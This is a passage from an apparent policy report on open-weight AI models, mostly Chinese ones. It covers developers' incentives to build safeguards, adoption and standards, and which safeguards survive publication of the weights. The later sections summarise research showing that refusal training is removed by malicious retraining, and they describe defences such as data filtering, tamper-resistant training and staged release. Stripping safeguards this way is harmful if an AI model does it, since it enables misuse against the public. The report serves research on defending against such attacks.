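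Openness alone cannot explain how strong a model's safeguards are, because developers of open models behave differently from one another. According to Commey, OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by retraining it as a malicious user might. OpenAI had a closed-model business to protect, so this is modest evidence that revenue encourages care. But K2 Think and Jais 3 differed greatly in their refusals even though they were equally open and released for the same motive, so the teams' skill and priorities must matter a good deal too.

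### A model with two kinds of safeguard

A little algebra helps to show where the motive enters. Suppose a backer spends *v* million dollars on visible safeguards and *r* million on robust ones. It wants to maximise revenue plus influence, with influence valued in money, minus what it spends and minus its share of the harm:

U = A·ln(1 + v) + B·ln(1 + r) − v − r − s·H

H = H₀ − E·ln(1 + v) − D·ln(1 + r)

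*A* and *B* measure how strongly revenue and influence together respond to visible and robust safeguards. *B* can be negative if robust safeguards drive users away or delay the release. *H* is the harm the model does to everyone, *H₀* is the harm it would do without safeguards, and *E* and *D* measure how much harm each kind of safeguard prevents. The backer bears a share *s* of the harm, from 0 to 1. The natural logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns, so the tenth million spent achieves less than the first. *H₀* is large enough to keep the harm above zero.

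One more dollar of robust spending brings the backer (B + sD)/(1 + r) dollars. It keeps spending until that figure falls to one dollar, which happens at

r = B + sD − 1.

If B + sD is 1 or less, even the first dollar does not pay for itself, so robust spending is zero. This happens when the backer's share of the harm, s, is at most (1 − B)/D. The same steps give v = A + sE − 1 for visible safeguards.

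This condition is the same whether the backer seeks revenue or influence. It depends on whether the people the backer wants to please notice robust safeguards (*B*), how much of the harm the backer bears (*s*), and how much harm the spending on safeguards prevents (*D*). A seller whose customers care only about a model's manners can have the same *B* as a state courting ministries with the same priority.

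The numbers below are invented, with D = 20 and E = 10 throughout.

| Backer | A | B | s | Visible spending | Robust spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with some demanding business customers | 10 | 2 | 10% | $10.0m | $3.0m |
| Influence-seeker | 8 | 0 | 4% | $7.4m | $0 |
| Influence-seeker that fears a scandal | 8 | 3 | 4% | $7.4m | $2.8m |
| Influence-seeker that suffers much of the harm at home | 8 | 0 | 25% | $9.5m | $4.0m |

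The ordinary influence-seeker still builds a polite model that refuses plainly harmful requests, but it spends nothing on making those refusals last, because its share of the harm is just below the 5 per cent at which it would start to spend on robust safeguards. An influence-seeker that fears a scandal spends almost as much on them as the seller, and one that suffers a quarter of the harm at home spends more than the seller. All three influence-seekers and the seller spend far less than the $19 million a backer would spend if it bore all the harm and gained no customers or goodwill from robust safeguards.

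Suppose next that retraining removes most of the protection, so that *D* drops from 20 to 5. The seller's robust spending halves to $1.5 million, while the state with large domestic harms cuts its robust spending from $4 million to $250,000. The state cuts more because it was paying to prevent harm, whereas the seller was paying partly to satisfy customers, who may keep rewarding a safeguard that no longer achieves much.

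The model leaves out the option of keeping the weights private, which DeepSeek's new policy at least allows. For a backer that bears a large share of the harm, keeping them private may be cheaper and more effective than any robust safeguard.

### Commey's welfare model

Commey instead asks whether society gains when a laboratory publishes a model useful for both attack and defence. He compares four policies: controlled access through a hosted or restricted service; early access for selected defenders, followed by publication; immediate publication with safeguards; and immediate publication with almost none. He calculates welfare as the model's benefit minus its harm over time, with the future discounted, and then subtracts a one-off amount for things nobody can undo, such as the copying of weights.

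When a laboratory withholds its model, the effect depends largely on who can get a similar one elsewhere. Skilled adversaries, such as a state agency or a criminal group, may steal one or use a foreign release. In Commey's baseline, they take about 1.05 years on average to get one and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years, so restriction gives the adversaries an advantage.

Suppose instead that the laboratory publishes at once. The expected gain to each group after *t* years is q·e^(−λt), where *q* is the model's usefulness to that group and *λ* is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, then after one year the adversaries have gained about 39 per cent of its value to them and the defenders about 50 per cent, because more defenders would still have lacked a substitute. Casual attackers, who have almost no other source,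 gain nearly all of the model's value to them. Publication can narrow the gap between adversaries and defenders while increasing the total amount of dangerous ability in circulation.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the model's inputs. Higher welfare is better, and only the differences matter.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
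|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publication with almost no safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider input ranges, controlled access is best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, almost level with safeguarded publication. It is best far more often when casual misuse is high, rising from 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 per cent in the highest.

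Commey's model assumes that skilled adversaries can remove any safeguard from published weights. Publishing with safeguards is still usually better than publishing without them, because in the model's baseline the safeguards deter 62 per cent of casual misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by only 13 per cent. This is a good argument for visible safeguards, even removable ones. Because the model includes no robust safeguards, it cannot show how valuable they would be.

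Each government controls only part of the process. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. American support for open models may help defenders at home while giving adversaries abroad a substitute sooner. If a hostile state already has an adequate model, withholding another does not reduce that state's abilities and may deprive defenders of a tool. Restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others. Commey recommends that anyone reviewing a release take national policies into account and revisit the decision when those policies change.

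This calculation counts harm equally wherever it falls. A real government may discount harm to foreigners, which would make it more willing to publish than Commey's social planner. The private laboratory in Commey's model similarly weighs its profit against the share of the harm it bears. It may publish too readily when publication wins adoption or sets a standard and others suffer the misuse. It may also restrict access too much, because controlled access protects its subscription income. A developer seeking influence would therefore tend to release too readily, while one seeking revenue would sometimes be too restrictive.

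### What would tell the views apart

The views make different predictions about published weights, and outsiders can check many of them by retraining the models.

| View | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Seeking influence weakens the reason to pay | Among open models of similar ability and age, those from developers that depend on sales withstand retraining better, while ordinary refusals look much alike |
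| A state has more trust to lose | After a public failure, state-backed developers strengthen their next weights more than companies do, and foreign ministries begin to ask for retraining tests |
| A state suffers harm at home | Weights resist best where misuse would reach the backer's own territory |
| A funder without sales can wait | State-funded institutes hold weights back for longer, especially after bad test results |
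| Openness decides | Published weights are about equally easy to strip whatever the developer's motive, and each developer protects its hosted service better |

Comparisons between developers are hard to interpret, because richer and more skilled teams will probably build better safeguards whatever they want from a release. Changes within one developer are more informative. DeepSeek, for example, may sell shares in 2027. If it began to build more robust safeguards only after it had shareholders and more paying customers, that would support the argument that seeking revenue gives developers a stronger reason to build them.

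If DeepSeek offered a model through its API but withheld the weights, the reason would be harder to identify. Its December policy could require this for safety, but a company that wanted more API income would do the same. Published test results showing that the model had failed the conditions for open release would make the safety explanation much more credible.

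## What free releases have won in adoption and standards

Whether free models bring their backer influence depends on who uses them and why. Chinese models have clearly won a large following among programmers, but there is much less evidence that this has given China a say over standards or anything else.

### Counting the users of a free file

Chinese models' share of the world's AI use is anything from 6 per cent to almost half, depending on what one counts.

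| Measure | Period | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, without duplicates | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, later count | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| New models from South Korean accounts, by the model they build on | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% |
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | about 6% | about 93% |

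The count ending in August 2025 comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's internal records because they are more precise than its public counters. The paper covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads since June 2020. The Chinese and American shares add up to only a third, largely because many popular models have no clear home country. Such models come from individuals and scattered groups, and they account for about half of all downloads over four years (Hugging Face, 2026). Many are adapted versions of Chinese or American models, so the national shares probably understate both countries' contributions.

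Xinhua cited Chinese models' 41 per cent share of downloads to celebrate them, and the chairmen of two US House committees cited it to warn against them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The Chinese share had risen from 17 per cent, but the American share also more than doubled, probably because the later count left out most of the models with no home country. The American figure and the dates come from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of Hugging Face's data. China's lead grew modestly, with Chinese downloads exceeding American ones by 8 per cent in the earlier count and 12 per cent in the later one. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* looked at downloads of models less than a year old. If the 41 per cent figure has the same limit, it also omits older American models that people still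 use.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company's automated tests may download the same small model every time they run, while a bank may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times as large. Models near the median size typically search, label or sort documents, and few people would consider them rivals to ChatGPT.

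The largest download totals are the hardest to interpret because they presumably include repeated downloads and downloads from sites other than Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all developers combined in five years. China's industry ministry claims over 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models.

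Derivatives are better evidence of adoption, since making one takes some work. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 counting every model labeled Qwen. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448 and was growing by about 200 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. But many derivatives are only compressed copies of the original, and about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

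The South Korean figures come from a study by Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank. Ma (2026) summarises the study in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chinese models underlay only 1.2 per cent of new South Korean releases in 2023. Of the 1,845 models in the 2026 sample, 864 were built on Alibaba's Qwen and fewer than 50 on models from all other Chinese developers combined. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* likewise found at the start of 2026 that few people had adopted models from Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Most of China's success in adoption belongs to Alibaba, the most plainly commercial of the leading Chinese developers.

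Web traffic measures use rather than downloads. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, estimated visits from 135 countries to the websites of 20 Chinese and American chatbot services. When DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months, then fell by more than half. Over the first eight months of 2025, it exceeded 10 per cent in 30 countries and 20 per cent in 11. The biggest gains were in developing countries and those with close ties to China, such as Yemen, where the share rose from 5 to 35 per cent. Services from other countries drew only 0.15 per cent of all visits, so any Gulf services had a very small share.

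These figures are more than a year old and omit phone apps, APIs and models that people run on their own machines. Wang and Siler-Evans therefore think the figures probably understate the use of Chinese models. The figures also cover different people from the South Korean study. East Asia was among the regions where Chinese chatbots gained least, yet South Korean programmers often build on Qwen.

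OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many AI models, measures how much text they process. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in February that Chinese models had processed 5.16 trillion tokens, or word fragments, against 2.7 trillion for American ones. However, Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter appeals more to independent programmers and startups short of money than to large companies. Its data also miss small models that run locally, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out, so the errors go in both directions.

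The most careful study of actual use, Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers science. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used a language model in the research itself, excluding those that only mentioned one or used it to help write the paper. Among papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44 per cent used an open-weight family and 22 per cent used Qwen. But Chinese researchers account for much of this use. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open-weight models appear in 37.1 per cent of papers with an author affiliated with a Chinese institution and 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, other open-weight models were twice as common as Chinese ones.

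The gap between claims and data is widest for Africa. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist of Baidu, as saying that African countries use Chinese models "far more than American models". Ng gives no figures, and the web traffic does not support him, since Chinese services passed 20 per cent in so few countries. He may still be right about models that African developers download and adapt, but The Wire China explains that the users of adapted models are very hard to count.

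### What adopters choose on

The best evidence of why American companies use Chinese models comes from a hostile source. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into these companies, for which they obtained documents and briefings from three of them.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb publicly explained its choice by saying that Qwen is "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China quoted those words in a letter to the company.

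DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses AI to review its programmers' code. It sends the simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and the harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that this pair cost less than the company's previous setup, which used only Anthropic models, and beat it on DoorDash's own tests.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. A company that wants to sell a model under its own name needs weights it can retrain, and the developers of the best American models do not release theirs. In the ranking the chairmen consulted, the strongest American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

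Price matters to companies with a lot of traffic, although list prices exaggerate the savings. The South Korean study found that Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as the top models for the same amount of output. They cost about a quarter as much over a full set of test problems, presumably because they wrote more to reach an answer. That is still a large saving for a customer service department.

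Lower prices give members of the public little reason to leave ChatGPT, because around 98 per cent of its users pay nothing. Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that price, language support and diplomacy do not explain which chatbots people visit. They suspect that lower quality held Chinese services back until R1, but do not settle what has driven choices since then. China announced AI cooperation earlier than the United States and with more countries, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy has much effect on ordinary users.

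Diplomacy could matter more for agreements between governments. In *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Lim and Wen (2026) expect diplomacy to affect whose technology countries depend on. Governments also have a stronger interest in control. Sharma quotes a Malaysian description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and the government-backed AI Singapore programme chose Qwen for its latest regional model. The region's best-known projects use both Chinese and American models to avoid depending on either country.

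Malaysia's experience shows that downloading a model can give a country little control. In 2025 the government announced a "sovereign" AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. In July 2026 Xinhua still listed the announcement among the successes of Chinese open models, without mentioning the retraction.

Safety hardly appears among the companies' reported reasons, except in the sense of keeping data safe. The House committees accept that running Qwen on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But none of the reported reasons concerns what a stranger might do with the same weights. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), says that companies will "ignore security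 and safety issues" to save money at the start. That is a little unfair, because the committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, and some of those tests may have covered safety. But it does fit the weakness in the market argument, which is that buyers look for the defects that would hurt them.

### Washington's limits on its own use

The US government is the most important customer to have rejected Chinese models. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to what public bodies buy and use. American companies can still use Qwen to serve their own customers, and a ban on downloading the weights might not be lawful.

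The House chairmen go further, recommending that Chinese models be kept out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A rule on contract work would affect many companies that have never dealt with a Chinese developer, because anyone selling software to the government would have to know which models it contained. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's models and their origins. Without such a list, Cursor's customers had no easy way to learn that Composer 2 came from Moonshot.

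Such limits may protect the government, but they do little to encourage robust safeguards because they depend on where a model comes from. A Chinese developer that made its weights much harder to misuse would still lose the sale. The chairmen also call for systematic testing of Chinese models. Published results might influence buyers elsewhere, who can still choose the safer of two Chinese models.

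### Committee votes and number formats

Influence over formal standards would be more valuable, and Huawei is an example of a company that has it. Huawei leads in declared 5G standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that anyone following the standard must use. It also had the standing to propose a new internet architecture at the International Telecommunication Union. Releasing a model under an ordinary open-source licence gives its developer no comparable control, because the licence grants everyone the right to use the model.

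There is no good public evidence that a formal standards body has adopted a Chinese proposal because its members use Chinese models. WAICO is too new to show whether rules spread along with technology. Chen Jing, an analyst Ma interviewed, says adoption could give China a greater role in technical standards, but offers no example.

De facto standards offer better evidence, and the most interesting case is the format in which DeepSeek stores numbers. Storing a model's weights in a less precise format saves memory and time, but the full benefit requires a chip with circuits that can calculate in that format. A popular model can therefore give chipmakers a reason to design circuits for the format it uses.

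In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a little-known format, which it said was meant for China's next generation of chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's newest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. Sharma reasonably takes this as a sign of deliberate coordination.

So far the format shows influence only inside China, over companies that already had good reason to cooperate. Sharma herself says that no model is a standard yet, because engineers can adapt a Chinese model to American chips in days. A foreign chipmaker changing its designs to suit DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence. The closest software equivalent is the change K3 prompted in vLLM, which was useful but small, and Moonshot itself copied American API formats.

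Qwen has a stronger claim than DeepSeek to being a de facto standard. theCUBE Research argues that a model family covering every size can become a standard because developers can move from a small local model to a large hosted one without switching families. Researchers already treat Qwen as a standard point of comparison. It appears in 62.1 per cent of the 2026 papers that use several model families, almost as often as OpenAI's GPT models. This gives Alibaba prestige and plenty of free testing, but it is hard to see what the Chinese state could demand in return.

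None of these figures measures goodwill. A programmer in Seoul can build on Qwen because it is cheap, without thinking any better of Beijing. Ng argues that models carry their makers' values, for example in how they answer questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether users notice those values or change their minds.

### The comparison with Huawei

Many American politicians expect Chinese AI to repeat the history of Chinese telecoms equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE was dangerous. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China think AI could be worse. Anyone can download a model, alter it, rename it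 and build it into another product, and buyers may never learn where the model came from.

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, accepts part of the comparison but thinks Washington has drawn the wrong lesson from it. In her view, Huawei's power came from being a supplier that customers could not do without. The usual fear was that China would spy through Huawei's equipment or switch it off in a war, but there is no publicly confirmed case of state espionage through a backdoor in Huawei's products.

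Her best example is Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. The deal brought benefits, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power by awarding enormous contracts without competition that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

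Sharma agrees that the comparison with telecoms equipment fails for the weights themselves. A ministry can copy Qwen for free, but Ethiopia could not do that with its network. Telecoms equipment was expensive, and buyers could get cheap credit for it. Users of free weights still have to pay for chips, cloud services and engineers, and she expects dependence to develop through those purchases.

Huawei opened a group of data centres in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside them. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhipu offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure.

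But an offer or a training course leaves a country far from Ethiopia's position. American companies run similar courses, and African governments' AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. A ministry can therefore use a Chinese model without buying anything else from China, as Airbnb does. Malaysia's plan to combine DeepSeek with Huawei chips came closer to the telecoms pattern, but it lasted less than a day.

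### What it costs to leave

DoorDash told the House committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. By contrast, the removal of Chinese equipment from rural American networks is unfinished after six years, and its approved cost has grown from $1.9 billion to $4.98 billion.

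DoorDash has good engineers and knows which models it uses. A company that bought a product containing a renamed Chinese model would first have to find out that the model was there, which is the problem the chairmen emphasise. But a model that is hard to trace is not necessarily hard to replace, and a list of components would help with tracing.

A ministry with a derivative such as Sunflower is somewhere between these cases. It could train a different base model on the local-language text it has already collected, which is probably the hardest part to obtain, but it would have to pay for the training and testing again. For a government with one small contractor, that might be enough to delay a switch for years.

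The decline of Meta's Llama is the strongest evidence that most developers can switch easily. Llama was free and well known, and it appeared in 58.7 per cent of scientific papers that used several model families in 2024, but in 41.3 per cent by 2026. In South Korea, the share of new releases built on American models of any kind fell from 79.5 per cent in 2023 to 35.9 per cent in 2026. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and that model makers who stop releasing updates lose ground quickly, so Qwen could lose users as fast as it gained them.

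This limits the influence that China can expect from its free models, and it gives users some leverage if they ever want robust safeguards.

Sharma, too, thinks dependence comes mainly from needing the next version of a model. If Beijing withheld it, countries would have to switch to another family of models or fall behind, and switching would be harder if their tools and their engineers' training had come to depend on Chinese models. She suggests watching Southeast Asia, where the dependence would become serious if the big regional projects stopped using American models alongside Chinese ones.

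## Which safeguards last after the weights are public, and what they cost

Publishing a model's weights weakens some safeguards much more than others. This gives some reason to doubt that a developer's motive hardly matters after publication, because that view assumes that nobody knows how to build safeguards that last.

| Safeguard | How well it lasts |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, account bans | Only on services whose operators choose to run them |
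| Refusal training | Travels with the weights, but a little retraining can remove it |
| Training meant to resist tampering | Travels with the weights and can slow an attacker down, but often fails independent tests |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Withholding the weights | Lasts until the developer publishes them, someone steals them or a rival releases an equally capable model |

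### Filters and refusals

A hosted service can use a second, smaller model to screen every request and answer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* from Concordia AI and Zhipu (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can leave such filters off. Publishing a filter alongside the model may still be worthwhile, since it gives honest companies something to build on and deters casual misuse.

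Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights, so it remains in place when they are published. However, it does not survive a determined attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. It counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that has lost its abilities poses little danger. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests, all 21 scored above 0.74 after the worst attack, including five versions of Meta's Llama that other researchers had specially hardened.

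Most people who misuse a model without safeguards will not have removed the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can remove them and republish the model for everyone else. Honest users also sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it on harmless text. A ministry that adapts a free model to its own languages should therefore test the adapted version's refusals, even if the original passed.

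The largest models take a lot of computing power to run or retrain, which gives some protection. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The protection is limited, though, because such groups can probably do the most harm.

### Deep Ignorance

A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but differed in which documents the team removed from their training data.

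The stricter filter discarded every document with two or more terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a second program, which kept those it classed as harmless. The team then gave the models a quiz about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they had first dropped the questions that a model could answer by guesswork. On the harder form of the quiz, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

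O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on relevant scientific papers, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, or about 300 million tokens, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) prices an H100 at $4 an hour, so the filtering would have cost about $11,500. A developer with 50 times as much text might pay nearly $600,000, which is still a small part of the cost of training a leading model. Retraining a model to undo the filtering may cost much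 less. The paper estimates that one retraining run costs about $50.

The $50 doesn't include the cost of getting suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the real obstacle. The quiz and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker could probably spend less, but might still need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case without that obstacle. They left virus proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein properties, then restored the lost ability by retraining on those proteins. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the retraining cost no more than about $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, which is a mildly hopeful sign for safeguarding much larger models.

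Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, but no combination they tried withstood retraining and supplied information together. Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior, since removing abusive text from the training data does not reliably produce a model that behaves well. The models tested were also small and not trained as chatbots, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a model like Kimi K3.

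Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works when precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, as they do for much of biology. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which no developer would want to leave out.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Another approach is to rehearse the attack. During safety training, the developer retrains a copy of the model to behave badly and records how its weights shift. The developer then adjusts the original so that it would still behave safely after such a shift. If θ stands for the weights, δ for the shift and L for the model's error on a set of safe answers, the developer minimises

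α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much surviving the attack counts compared with behaving well when there is no attack.

This version comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The best-known earlier method simulated a new attack for every adjustment to the model, which took too much compute when the attacks were long. O'Brien and colleagues left that method out of their comparison for this reason and because others had found that it made models less fluent and still failed. The Tsinghua method, PATCHER, reuses each simulated attack for many adjustments.

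PATCHER's results are good but uneven. In one test on a small Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 18 per cent of the time after the model was retrained on harmful examples, compared with 56 per cent for a model that had only ordinary safety training. With a different set of harmful examples, the figures were 71 and 76 per cent. The second result is more worrying in practice, because a developer cannot choose which examples an attacker will use.

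Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, intervened earlier, during the main training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to restore the model's grasp of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times at 113 million parameters to twenty times at 1 billion. General ability declined little, but ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined more.

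Even after the twentyfold increase, two million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text the model was originally trained on. The much larger figure in *Deep Ignorance* does not show that filtering alone is the stronger method, because Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery differently from O'Brien and colleagues.

Outsiders need to check any such result. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of retraining, while independent testers defeat them in several hundred. A backer that paid for tamper-resistant training today would be funding a method that is still experimental.

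### Retraining your own model before release

Because refusals are so easy to remove, testing whether a model refuses is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with the weights. A developer can learn more by attacking its own model before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch.

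OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and it almost completely stopped without losing other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, it beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one internal test and lost on the others. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its threshold for high risk. The retrained model was generally slightly ahead of existing open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. In hacking, it did worse than o3, and without hints it failed every simulated attack on a computer network. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

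Such a test can give good evidence that a release would add little to what attackers already have. OpenAI's comparison was cautious in that the team did not retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it probably was.

A test like this can't show the most that an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small datasets, and did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from its training data. They also used questions as a substitute for real attacks, which nobody can safely try. Attackers' methods will improve after the release, when it is too late to act on a worse result.

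Comparing a new model with existing ones also has the same weakness as DeepSeek's December policy, because each release can make the next one easier to approve. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

Filtering apparently has to be strict to achieve much. According to the study, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model was about as good at biology as one would expect without the filtering.

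Thoroughly imitating a rich attacker may cost a developer something like the attacker's million dollars, and it requires people who are hard to find. For one of OpenAI's tests, biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and 12 experts answered the test's questions to set a human baseline.

### Releasing in stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes several stages between a closed model and a free download. Selected defenders first use the model through an API to find and patch weaknesses. Some then retrain it on the company's computers to build better defences, while vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. The company can stop at any stage if the evidence is bad.

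Hosted retraining is the most interesting of these stages because it gives users much of what makes open weights attractive, while the provider can still watch for abuse and cut someone off. That control is a drawback for a ministry that wants independence, since a foreign company could end its access. Thinking Machines runs a service of this kind, so it has a business reason to recommend hosted retraining.

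Four outside organisations tested the company's own Inkling models, and company staff retrained versions to comply with harmful requests. They concluded that the models added no material risk to what was already available. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company published Inkling's weights immediately but withheld those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing.

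Zhipu used a shorter version of staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to delay the weights by two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners try the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this brief restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their models that are best at hacking.

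Two weeks is not long to patch the world's software, and is far shorter than the illustrative estimate of 24 weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used the weights afterwards.

Tse and colleagues propose a stricter rule: a developer would release a model freely only if the risk remained acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards. Models that needed extra safeguards would be released in stages or to approved users, and those that crossed a red line would not be released at all. Zhipu helped write this rule, and the framework cites GLM-5.3 as a good example, so outsiders will want to see whether the company follows the rule when a rival is about to release a better model.

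### The costs an influence-seeker would mind

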